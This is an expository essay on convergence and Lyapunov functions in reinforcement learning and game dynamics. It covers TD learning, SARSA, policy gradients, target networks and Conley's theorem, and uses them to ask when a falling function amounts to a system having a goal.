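If this were gradient descent on a smooth function L, the slopes of L would be a − b in the a direction and b − 1 in the b direction. Differentiating the first slope by b would have to give the same result as differentiating the second by a, but the results are −1 and 0, so no such function exists. Equivalently, the matrix that multiplies the estimates, with rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1), is asymmetric because b affects a but a doesn't affect b. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) likewise concludes that TD(0), the version that looks one step ahead, does not follow the gradient of any function.

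Each update does reduce an error. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) describes it as one gradient step on a squared loss with a fixed target, after which the learner resets the target to its new estimates. The loss therefore changes at every step.

The asymmetry disappears when the process is reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes every transition as often in one direction as in the other. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) notes that the average update is then an exact gradient. The process above is not reversible, because it never goes from B to A.

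### Convergence without a gradient

Let u = a − 1 and v = b − 1 be the two errors. Then

d(u² + v²)/dt = 2u(v − u) − 2v² = −(u − v)² − u² − v²,

which is negative unless both errors are zero. The squared distance to the fixed point is therefore a Lyapunov function, although the update has no gradient. A single estimate can still get worse for a while. If a starts at the correct value of 1 and b starts at 0, a drops to 0.63 before it recovers.

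The asymmetry doesn't stop the estimates from converging here, because it only pushes them perpendicular to the line from the fixed point. The motion is gradient descent on (u² − uv + v²)/2 plus this push, which is (v/2, −u/2). The push alone would move the estimates in a circle around the fixed point, like the two players in the xy game.

Most problems have too many states for separate estimates, so the learner describes each state by a few features and predicts a weighted sum of them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that such linear estimates converge with probability one if the learner trains on the states as the process visits them. They assume that the step sizes shrink suitably and that no feature is redundant. If θ stands for the weights and θ* for their limit, the average motion is dθ/dt = −M(θ − θ*).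 The matrix M is generally asymmetric, but xᵀMx is positive for every x other than zero, so

d‖θ − θ*‖²/dt = −2(θ − θ*)ᵀM(θ − θ*) < 0

until the weights reach θ*.

The fixed point is the set of estimates that two operations, applied in turn, leave unchanged. The first replaces each estimate with the expected next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, where discounting multiplies later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. The second replaces the results with the closest predictions that the features can express, giving more weight to states that the process visits more often. The first operation shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its original size, and the second never increases the distance, so there is exactly one fixed point.

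It need not be the best prediction. In the two-state example, suppose that the learner has a single weight w and must predict w in A and 2w in B. It can't get both right. One episode moves w in proportion to

(2w − w) + 2(1 − 2w) = 2 − 3w,

so w settles at 2/3. The predictions are then 2/3 and 4/3, and their squared errors add up to 0.222. The smallest possible total is 0.2, at w = 0.6, so a learner that starts there makes its predictions worse. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy limit the damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fixed point's root-mean-square error is at most about 2.3 times the smallest that the features allow.

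The true prediction error therefore fails the fixed-function criterion, while (w − 2/3)² meets the Lyapunov criterion. If the attractor defines the goal, the learner's goal is to predict 2/3 and 4/3, much as the pursuer's goal would be to stay 4 metres behind its target. The distance between the estimates and the result of applying the two operations above to them is lowest at this fixed point, and researchers have built true gradient methods with this distance as the objective. But this objective is only a substitute for the accurate predictions the engineer wanted.

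### Training on the wrong states

Suppose the one-weight learner updates only when it leaves A. Then dw/dt = w, and w grows without limit from any positive starting value. Each increase in w raises the prediction for A, but it raises the target by twice as much. Updates at B would correct this, and the weight converges if more than one update in five comes from B.

An update rule for a single weight always follows the gradient of some function, and this one steadily decreases −w²/2 as the weight diverges. Following a gradient is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a learner to converge.

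Leemon Baird proposed the best-known case of divergence in 1995. All rewards are zero, so setting every weight to zero gives perfect predictions. The learner evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh of seven states, but it trains on behaviour that visits all seven equally often. All seven estimates share one weight, which counts twice as much in the seventh. When the learner raises that weight to bring the other six estimates up to the seventh, the seventh rises faster, and the weights grow without bound. Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that gradient-based versions of temporal-difference learning later removed the divergence.

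For any fixed way of sampling two or more states, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a process and a feature for which TD(0) diverges. They also give an example of a nonlinear predictor that diverges even though it trains on the states the process visits, but they call it somewhat contrived. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) splits the condition for stability into two corresponding terms, one for training on the wrong states and one for nonlinearity. If their sum is negative in every direction, a small enough average step always brings the weights closer to a fixed point.

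### When behaviour changes with the estimates

So far the learner has evaluated a fixed policy. Q-learning and SARSA estimate the value of each action in each state and use those estimates to choose actions. The choice is usually ε-greedy, which means the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate in the next state, while SARSA's uses the estimate for the action the learner takes there. A small change in the weights can now change the policy, and therefore the states the learner trains on.

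Geoffrey Gordon constructed an example in 1996 in which SARSA keeps switching policies, a behaviour called chattering. In each episode, the learner chooses once between an action that leads to a reward of 2 and one that leads to a reward of 1. Each action first leads to its own intermediate state, but the learner uses the same estimate for both states. This shared estimate rises towards 2 when the learner mostly takes the better action and falls towards 1 when it mostly takes the worse one. The favoured action's own estimate follows the shared one more closely because the learner updates it more often. When the shared estimate falls, the favoured action's estimate therefore drops below the other action's, and the policy switches. If the learner takes the less favoured action 10 per cent of the time, the two policies average 1.9 and 1.1 in reward per episode.

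Gordon (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proves that for SARSA with linear estimates nothing worse than this can happen. The proof assumes that the policy changes only between episodes. While a policy stays fixed, the average update reduces the squared distance to that policy's own fixed point. There are finitely many policies, so all these points fit inside some ball. Far enough outside it, every policy's update points inwards. With a centre c and a large enough radius R,

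H(w) = max(0, ‖w − c‖ − R)²

falls on average outside the ball, whichever policy is in use, provided the steps are small enough. Inside the ball H is zero, so it gives no information about what happens there.

Once the steps have become small, the ball is an invariant set, and weights outside it move into it. Unlike the capped bottle, it therefore meets the attractor criterion, with H as its Lyapunov function. But the ball may not exclude any policy, whereas a thermostat's band excludes the wrong temperatures. Gordon's proof works for any centre, including zero, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. A ball around zero therefore contains weights for every policy that the features can express. Gordon concedes that the bound gives little reason to think the estimates are useful.

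Policies in such a region can differ as much as the problem allows. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists the combinations of method and problem that fail to converge. In the known counterexamples, the learner either diverges or oscillates between the best and worst possible policies.

To explain what happens inside the region, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, divide the space of weights into zones, one for each greedy policy. Within a zone, the weights move on average toward the point where they would settle if the policy never changed. If that point lies inside the same zone, it is an attractor. Otherwise the weights may cross into another zone, where they move toward a different point.

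The zones on either side of a border may both push the weights towards it. An ordinary differential equation can't describe the result, because the velocity jumps at the border. Gopalan and Thoppe use a differential inclusion, which allows any mixture of the two velocities there. The weights then slide along the border until they reach a point where some mixture of the velocities is zero. They stay near that point while the policy flips back and forth.

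One of their examples has two states, two actions and two weights, and its features can represent the correct values exactly. They ran a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN) that uses linear estimates instead of a neural network. All three runs started from the same weights, which already gave the best policy. One run ended at the best policy, one ended at a worse policy, and the third kept switching between two others. Their analysis finds an attractor for each outcome. In a second example, the weights approach a single attractor from any starting point. Its policy is the worst of the four available, yet the attractor criterion would count that policy as the learner's goal.

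Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that in Gordon's example, all three estimates settle at a common value if the steps shrink to zero. With the numbers above, that value could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9, depending on the run, and would equal the learner's average reward. The policy could still keep switching, so the process would look settled to someone watching the weights but not to someone watching the behaviour. The average criterion would also fail, because the average would differ between runs.

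Two changes remove some of these difficulties. The first is to keep a separate estimate for every action in every state. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the largest error in this table is then a Lyapunov function for Q-learning, so the estimates converge to the correct values even though the velocity still jumps. The second is to let action probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates. *Convergence of SARSA with linear function approximation* (2023) reports an earlier proof that a related method then has at least one fixed point, though the proof doesn't show that learning reaches it.

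### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The true gradient of the discounted return multiplies the contribution of the decision at step t by γᵗ, because rewards late in an episode count for less. Most implementations omit this factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update, despite its name, need not be the gradient of any function.

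Their example has two decisions, and the learner earns a reward of 1 only if it gets both right. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing correctly, each controlled by its own parameter, and let p′ and q′ be their slopes with respect to those parameters. The common update is

dθ₁/dt = γp′q and dθ₂/dt = pq′.

The first expression is a slope of the discounted return γpq, and the second is a slope of the undiscounted return pq. Their cross-derivatives, γp′q′ and p′q′, differ whenever γ is below 1, so the update isn't the gradient of any function. The undiscounted return still rises along every path, at the rate γ(p′q)² + (pq′)², so the update meets the fixed-function criterion if that return was named in advance.

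In another of their examples, the update leads to the worst possible policy. The learner takes the right action with the same probability p in every state. The right action earns 1 in the first state and −2 in the second, where it also leads to a further 100. The wrong action earns −1 in the first state and 2 in the second, where it also leads to a loss of 100. The discount factor is zero, so the update credits each action only with its immediate reward. The first state pushes p up, but the second pushes it down twice as much, so p falls towards zero. The learner ends up with a total near −99 instead of 99. The true gradient of the discounted return depends only on the first state, so following it would raise p.

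With only one parameter, the update does follow a gradient, so a missing gradient isn't the cause of this. The update ascends 1 − 2p, the expected sum of the first two rewards, which is neither the discounted nor the undiscounted return.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms from a popular code library and found that all eight leave out the factor. Only one of the accompanying papers mentions this. Their theorem covers the plain update but not everything these algorithms add to it, such as stored data or bonuses for varied behaviour. They consider it an open question why methods without the factor work as well as they do in practice.

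### Slowly updated targets

DQN, which learned to play Atari games, computes its targets from a frozen copy of its network and refreshes the copy only occasionally, for example every 1,000 steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this turns learning into a series of ordinary prediction problems. Between refreshes, the learner follows the gradient of a fixed loss. Whether the whole process settles depends on how the network changes from one refresh to the next.

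Freezing the target can stop the divergence in Baird's example. The learner has eight weights for seven states, so it can match any targets exactly if it has long enough between copies. With a discount factor of 0.99, all seven estimates then become 0.99 times the last copy's estimate for the seventh state, so they shrink to zero over repeated copies. Freezing doesn't help in the one-weight example with updates only at A, because the learner moves w to twice its frozen value, and w doubles with every copy.

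Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives a condition that separates such cases for Q-learning with linear estimates. The condition concerns a hypothetical learner that fits each frozen target perfectly. Each policy multiplies this learner's error by a different matrix, and the error must shrink in the long run whatever order the policies come in. If it does, a learner that takes small enough steps has estimates that converge to the exact fixed point whenever the interval between copies is long enough. The same holds if the copy follows the learner slowly enough instead of jumping. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) applies the same kind of test to Q-learning without a frozen copy, but Lee points out that passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

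Lee's proof uses a Lyapunov function that is a weighted sum, over future steps, of the worst errors any sequence of policies could produce. Like the remaining search time of Ashby's homeostat, this function is unlikely to be a goal that anyone set.

Earlier proofs usually also required changes to the algorithm. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026) lists these changes, including limits on the size of the weights or estimates and penalties on large weights. A penalty can move the fixed point. In the one-weight example with updates only at A, a strong enough penalty stops the divergence, but the learner then predicts 0 in both states, where the correct answer is 1.

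*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) studies how long to freeze the target when Q-learning uses a table. If E is the largest error in the table when the learner makes a copy, the expected error at the next copy is at most γE + η, where η is the error in fitting the frozen targets. A rough fit is enough early on, when E is large, but η has to shrink as E does, so the learner should wait longer between copies as training goes on. The paper's schedule lengthens the interval by a factor of γ^(−2/3) each time, which doubles it about every 103 copies if γ is 0.99.

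They also trained DQN to land a simulated spacecraft, using plain stochastic gradient descent. With short intervals, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium intervals, learning was fast at first but levelled off, and with long ones it was slow but successful. Lengthening the intervals during training made the runs that began with short ones much more stable.

These guarantees cover tabular and linear estimates, and Lee's also assumes that the learner samples states and actions with fixed frequencies. An ε-greedy learner changes those frequencies whenever its policy changes. The three runs that Gopalan and Thoppe started at the best policy used a frozen copy refreshed every eight steps, but two of them still ended with worse policies.

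## Learning rules in arbitrary games: a Lyapunov function that always exists

Some proofs that Q-learning converges use Lyapunov functions that nobody would call the learner's goal. A theorem Charles Conley published in 1978 guarantees a similar function for every continuous rule on a compact space, here a bounded set of states that includes its edges. The rule could describe how a marble rolls, how a population changes or how a group of players learns a game. If having such a function were enough for having a goal, almost everything that changes would have a goal.

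### Returning with the help of small jumps

Conley's theorem uses a looser kind of recurrence, called chain recurrence. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) explain it with an example in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*. Alice simulates a system on a computer that makes a small rounding error at every step. Bob secretly chooses each error, which can shift the result in any direction by less than some distance ε. A state is chain recurrent if Bob can bring the simulation back to it however small ε is. Fixed points and states on closed loops are chain recurrent because the system returns to them even without errors.

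Two chain recurrent states belong to the same chain component if, for every ε, Bob can take the simulation from each to the other. Conley proved that there is always a continuous function that is constant on each component, takes different values on different components, and decreases along the path from any state that is not chain recurrent.

On a disc of radius 2, the system dr/dt = r(1 − r²), dθ/dt = 1 has a limit cycle at radius 1. The centre and this circle are separate chain components, and no other state is chain recurrent. For example, a point at radius 0.5 reaches radius 0.84 after one unit of time. If Bob's jumps are shorter than 0.3, the point is still beyond radius 0.54 after the jump and after every later step, so he can never return it to radius 0.5.

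The earlier Lyapunov function for this circle, V = (r² − 1)², is also of Conley's kind and equals 1 at the centre and 0 on the circle.

The centre is a chain component even though it repels every nearby point, so a chain component need not be an attractor. In a coordination game, two players gain by making the same choice. Papadimitriou and Piliouras give one with five chain components, of which only two are attractors.

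### When the whole space is one component

Now let dr/dt = 0, so that every circle is a neutral cycle. Bob can stay on one circle and then jump to the next. If his jumps are just under 0.01, he needs about a hundred to get from radius 1 to the centre and about a hundred to get back. With smaller jumps he needs more, but he can still make both trips. The whole disc is therefore a single chain component, and Conley's function has the same value everywhere on it.

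Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that the same happens in a two-player zero-sum game under the replicator equation if some equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Almost every path in such a game is recurrent, so almost every state is chain recurrent. The set of chain recurrent states is closed, so the remaining states are chain recurrent too. Since the space of strategies is connected, it is all one component. The function that the theorem guarantees is therefore constant and gives no information about where play is going.

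The opposite extreme is a potential game, where a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player gains or loses by switching actions. Papadimitriou and Piliouras show that under the replicator equation, the chain recurrent states of such a game are exactly the states where play does not change. The negative of the potential falls at all other states. Conley's theorem guarantees a Lyapunov function at both extremes, so we cannot use the existence of that function to tell a process that settles from one that cycles forever.

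### Components as the outcome of a game

Game theorists have traditionally treated the Nash equilibrium as the outcome of a game, usually on the grounds that players eventually reach it, but under many learning rules they don't. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose that the outcome should instead be the states that the players' learning keeps revisiting, which are grouped into chain components. Under this definition, every game behaves like a potential game, because some function falls until play reaches a chain component. *α-Rank* (2019) applies a related concept, the Markov–Conley chain, to evaluate AI agents that interact with one another.

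*The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) sets out formal criteria for such an outcome and notes that the set of all possible strategies would meet them but would not be informative. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, that set is the only chain component. Even a more informative component only predicts play, and the players need not want to end up in it.

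*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case for replacing the Nash equilibrium by proving that in some games no learning rule converges to equilibrium in a certain strict sense. The theorem covers continuous, deterministic rules under which players who reach an equilibrium stay there. Convergence here means that some continuous function is constant on each connected set of equilibria and falls everywhere else as the players learn.

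In their game, two players each have three actions, and the equilibria form a closed loop. If a rule converged to the loop in this sense, one could continuously shrink the whole space of strategies into a narrow band around the loop. That is impossible because the band has a hole and the space does not.

The definition excludes some rules under which every path ends at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues discuss a disc of radius 1 where each point (x, y) moves straight up at speed 1 − x² − y². The speed is zero on the rim, so every path comes to rest there. Suppose the rim is the set of equilibria. Each path inside the disc leads from the lower half of the rim to the upper half, so a function with the same value all round the rim can't fall along the whole path, because it must finish at the value where it began. The function −y does fall along every moving path, but its value varies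 around the rim. Bob can also use small jumps to bring a point back down along the rim, which makes the whole disc chain recurrent.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, described the result as showing that some starting points never lead to an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes clear that the theorem does not establish this. Even in the game with the loop, players can reach an equilibrium from every starting point by heading straight for one chosen in advance.

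The game is also degenerate, meaning that it relies on numerical coincidences absent from almost all games. Milionis and colleagues proved that in any non-degenerate game, moving straight toward a chosen equilibrium meets the strict definition, with the remaining distance as the Lyapunov function. For approximate equilibria, however, they found that the impossibility holds even without such coincidences, provided that play must stand still at every approximate equilibrium.

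### Functions that may be too hard to compute

To head straight for an equilibrium, someone has to know where it is. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether players could use a rule whose next step is efficient to compute, even if they needed an enormous number of steps. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Four classes of problem matter here:

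- P contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently.
- PPAD contains the problems that one can efficiently turn into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. They always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case.
- PLS contains problems of improving until stuck. Each candidate has a score, there is an efficient way to look for a better candidate, and the task is to find one that this method can't improve.
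- CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS. Most researchers believe that it is smaller than either.

A learning rule that heads straight for an equilibrium cannot be computed efficiently unless P = PPAD. The rule's direction at one point defines a line that passes through the equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to find the equilibria on a line efficiently. If we could compute each step efficiently, we could therefore find an equilibrium efficiently from a single step.

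Their more general theorem concerns any rule that converges uniformly to equilibrium, which means that some Lyapunov function falls everywhere except at equilibria. If both the rule and such a function were efficient to compute in every game, PPAD would equal CLS. The proof treats the function as a score. Each step of the rule improves it, and improvement stops only at an equilibrium, so finding an equilibrium becomes a PLS problem. Everything in PPAD would then be in PLS too, and so in CLS. (The proof assumes that the rule reaches an equilibrium after finitely many steps.)

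So if PPAD and CLS differ, as most researchers believe, an efficient rule could still lead players to equilibrium in every game, but no efficiently computable Lyapunov function could track their progress. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists, with or without such a function, unless P = PPAD.

They also explain why the conjecture may be hard to prove. Suppose an investigator can ask a rule for its next step from a limited number of states, and an adversary answers with tiny steps of a well-known rule that does not always converge. If P and PPAD differ, then in some games the adversary can afterwards complete these answers into a different rule that does converge to equilibrium. The investigator therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether the rule converges to equilibrium.

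### Some function and a named function

The claim that a Lyapunov function falls can mean that some function falls, which Conley's theorem nearly always guarantees, or that a function named in advance falls, which is much rarer. Chotibut and colleagues' study of drivers choosing between two roads illustrates the difference. The choice is a potential game, in which the potential works like a loss. If the roads are identical and a share x of the drivers takes the first one, the potential is proportional to x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at an even split.

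When the combined measure of demand and step size is 4, a 60–40 split becomes almost even the next day, and the potential falls. When the measure is 10, the same split becomes 36–64 and the potential rises from 0.520 to 0.542, then keeps rising towards about 0.75 as the traffic approaches its daily 85–15 alternation. Conley's theorem still guarantees a Lyapunov function, but that function has to be lower on the alternation than at the even split.

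The same distinction applies to the claim in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) that large language models, before reinforcement learning, are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". One reason the paper gives is that systems that optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, so a system picked at random has probability zero of being one. If any function that falls as the system runs counted as a loss, this would conflict with Conley's theorem, at least for continuous systems without randomness. But the paper specifies a fixed loss, so its claim is about a named function.

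A small example shows how far the claim holds. Let the loss be x² + y², and let the rule be

dx/dt = ax + by + p and dy/dt = cx + dy + q,

with all six constants drawn at random from the same bell curve. Unless p and q are both exactly zero, the state doesn't rest at the minimum, so the loss can't fall all the way there. The chance of two exact zeros is nil, as Hägele and colleagues say. If it is enough for the loss to fall outside some circle around the minimum, however, the chance is about 15 per cent. With three variables instead of two it is about 2.5 per cent, and it keeps shrinking as variables are added.

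The example supports their conclusion that a complicated system is unlikely to optimise a given loss by accident. It is weaker evidence about language models, because there is no standard way to pick a dynamical system at random, and trained models are not picked at random. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate this mechanism.

Their experiments instead measure how consistent a model's errors are. They gave models released in 2025 the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Inconsistent errors don't show that a model has no goal, since noise can also scatter a system that is drawn towards a target.

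In one experiment that does test a named function, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimiser moving downhill on a bowl-shaped loss, then let each one continue from its own predictions. Larger models reached lower losses, and their bias shrank faster than their variance, so most of their remaining error was variance. Smaller models lost track of the correct path and stalled, which reduced their variance. A test that checked only whether a model settles would favour the stalled models, even though their higher loss shows that they settled in the wrong place.

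### Whether the observer supplies the goal

If nearly every system has some function that falls over time, an observer who is free to choose the function can find a goal almost anywhere. *Defining optimization* describes the simplest version of this problem, which is that whatever a system ends up doing, someone can say it was optimising for exactly that outcome. The Dovetail group doesn't consider this a serious threat, but thinks a good definition has to deal with it.

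Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They criticise a definition by which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimises for that goal. In their view, this measures only how well an observer's model fits the system.

In one of their examples, watching a mouse run through a maze to a piece of cheese doesn't reveal whether it wants that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. In another, every route leads the mouse into a black hole, so random movement and the best possible pursuit of the black hole look the same. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole then depends on how the observer sets up the model.

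Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the choice of classifier may explain the result. The experiment leaves open whether someone could identify the task by testing a network's behavior.

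*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* places the observer's choice earlier, in deciding what belongs to the system. Its example is a gas in two chambers, with a demon at a small door who lets molecules pass only to the left. Considered alone, the gas ends up in the left chamber from any starting arrangement, as if it wanted to shrink. If the system includes the demon and its memory, it retains the information about where each molecule started and no longer converges. Conley's theorem gives the same result for closed mechanical systems confined to a bounded, connected space of states. Their motion preserves volume, so the whole space is one chain component and the Lyapunov function is constant, which means a falling function can appear only when the observer leaves out part of the system.

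This differs from the proposal Bedau rejected, that a system has a goal only if somebody cares where it ends up. The observer of the gas only has to choose a boundary and doesn't need to care about the result.

### What a function must do to count

The observer can make that choice freely but can't choose how well the resulting description predicts. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* accepts this limit. If the demon stops working on weekends, a model that treats the gas as wanting to shrink makes errors every weekend, and the observer needs a more complicated model. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure of fit describes a relation between a model and a system. But once somebody has fixed the model, how well it fits is a fact that others can check.

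The most important constraint is therefore that researchers specify the function before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, any recorded process that never repeats a state passes the test trivially, because the number of steps left in the recording falls by one each time, like the remaining search time of Ashby's homeostat. This function fits the data perfectly but gives no value for a state outside the recording.

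The function should also predict what happens after new disturbances. This requirement makes some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse testable. If someone replaces the cheese with a different kind, or with other food, the mouse should behave differently depending on which of the possible goals it has. No finite number of experiments can rule out every alternative, so we have to choose among the remaining functions by preferring simpler ones.

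Requiring the function to be computable is reasonable when it is used to make predictions, but it can be too strict as a condition on goals, which may need only a target that someone can recognise once it is reached. A chess player tries to checkmate the opponent even though nobody can efficiently compute how close an arbitrary position is to a forced win. Similarly, the result of Biggar and colleagues concerns a function that tracks progress towards an equilibrium, whereas checking whether a given state is an equilibrium is easy.

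These constraints exclude the recording and the constant function. They don't exclude the marble, whose energy meets them all.

They also don't always select a single function. When the drivers' measure is 10, the distance from the 85–15 alternation correctly predicts that a 60–40 split will become more uneven, while the potential predicts the opposite. If the drivers take smaller steps, which lowers the measure to 4, only the potential predicts correctly. Which function does better depends on whether the disturbances change the learning rule as well as the traffic.
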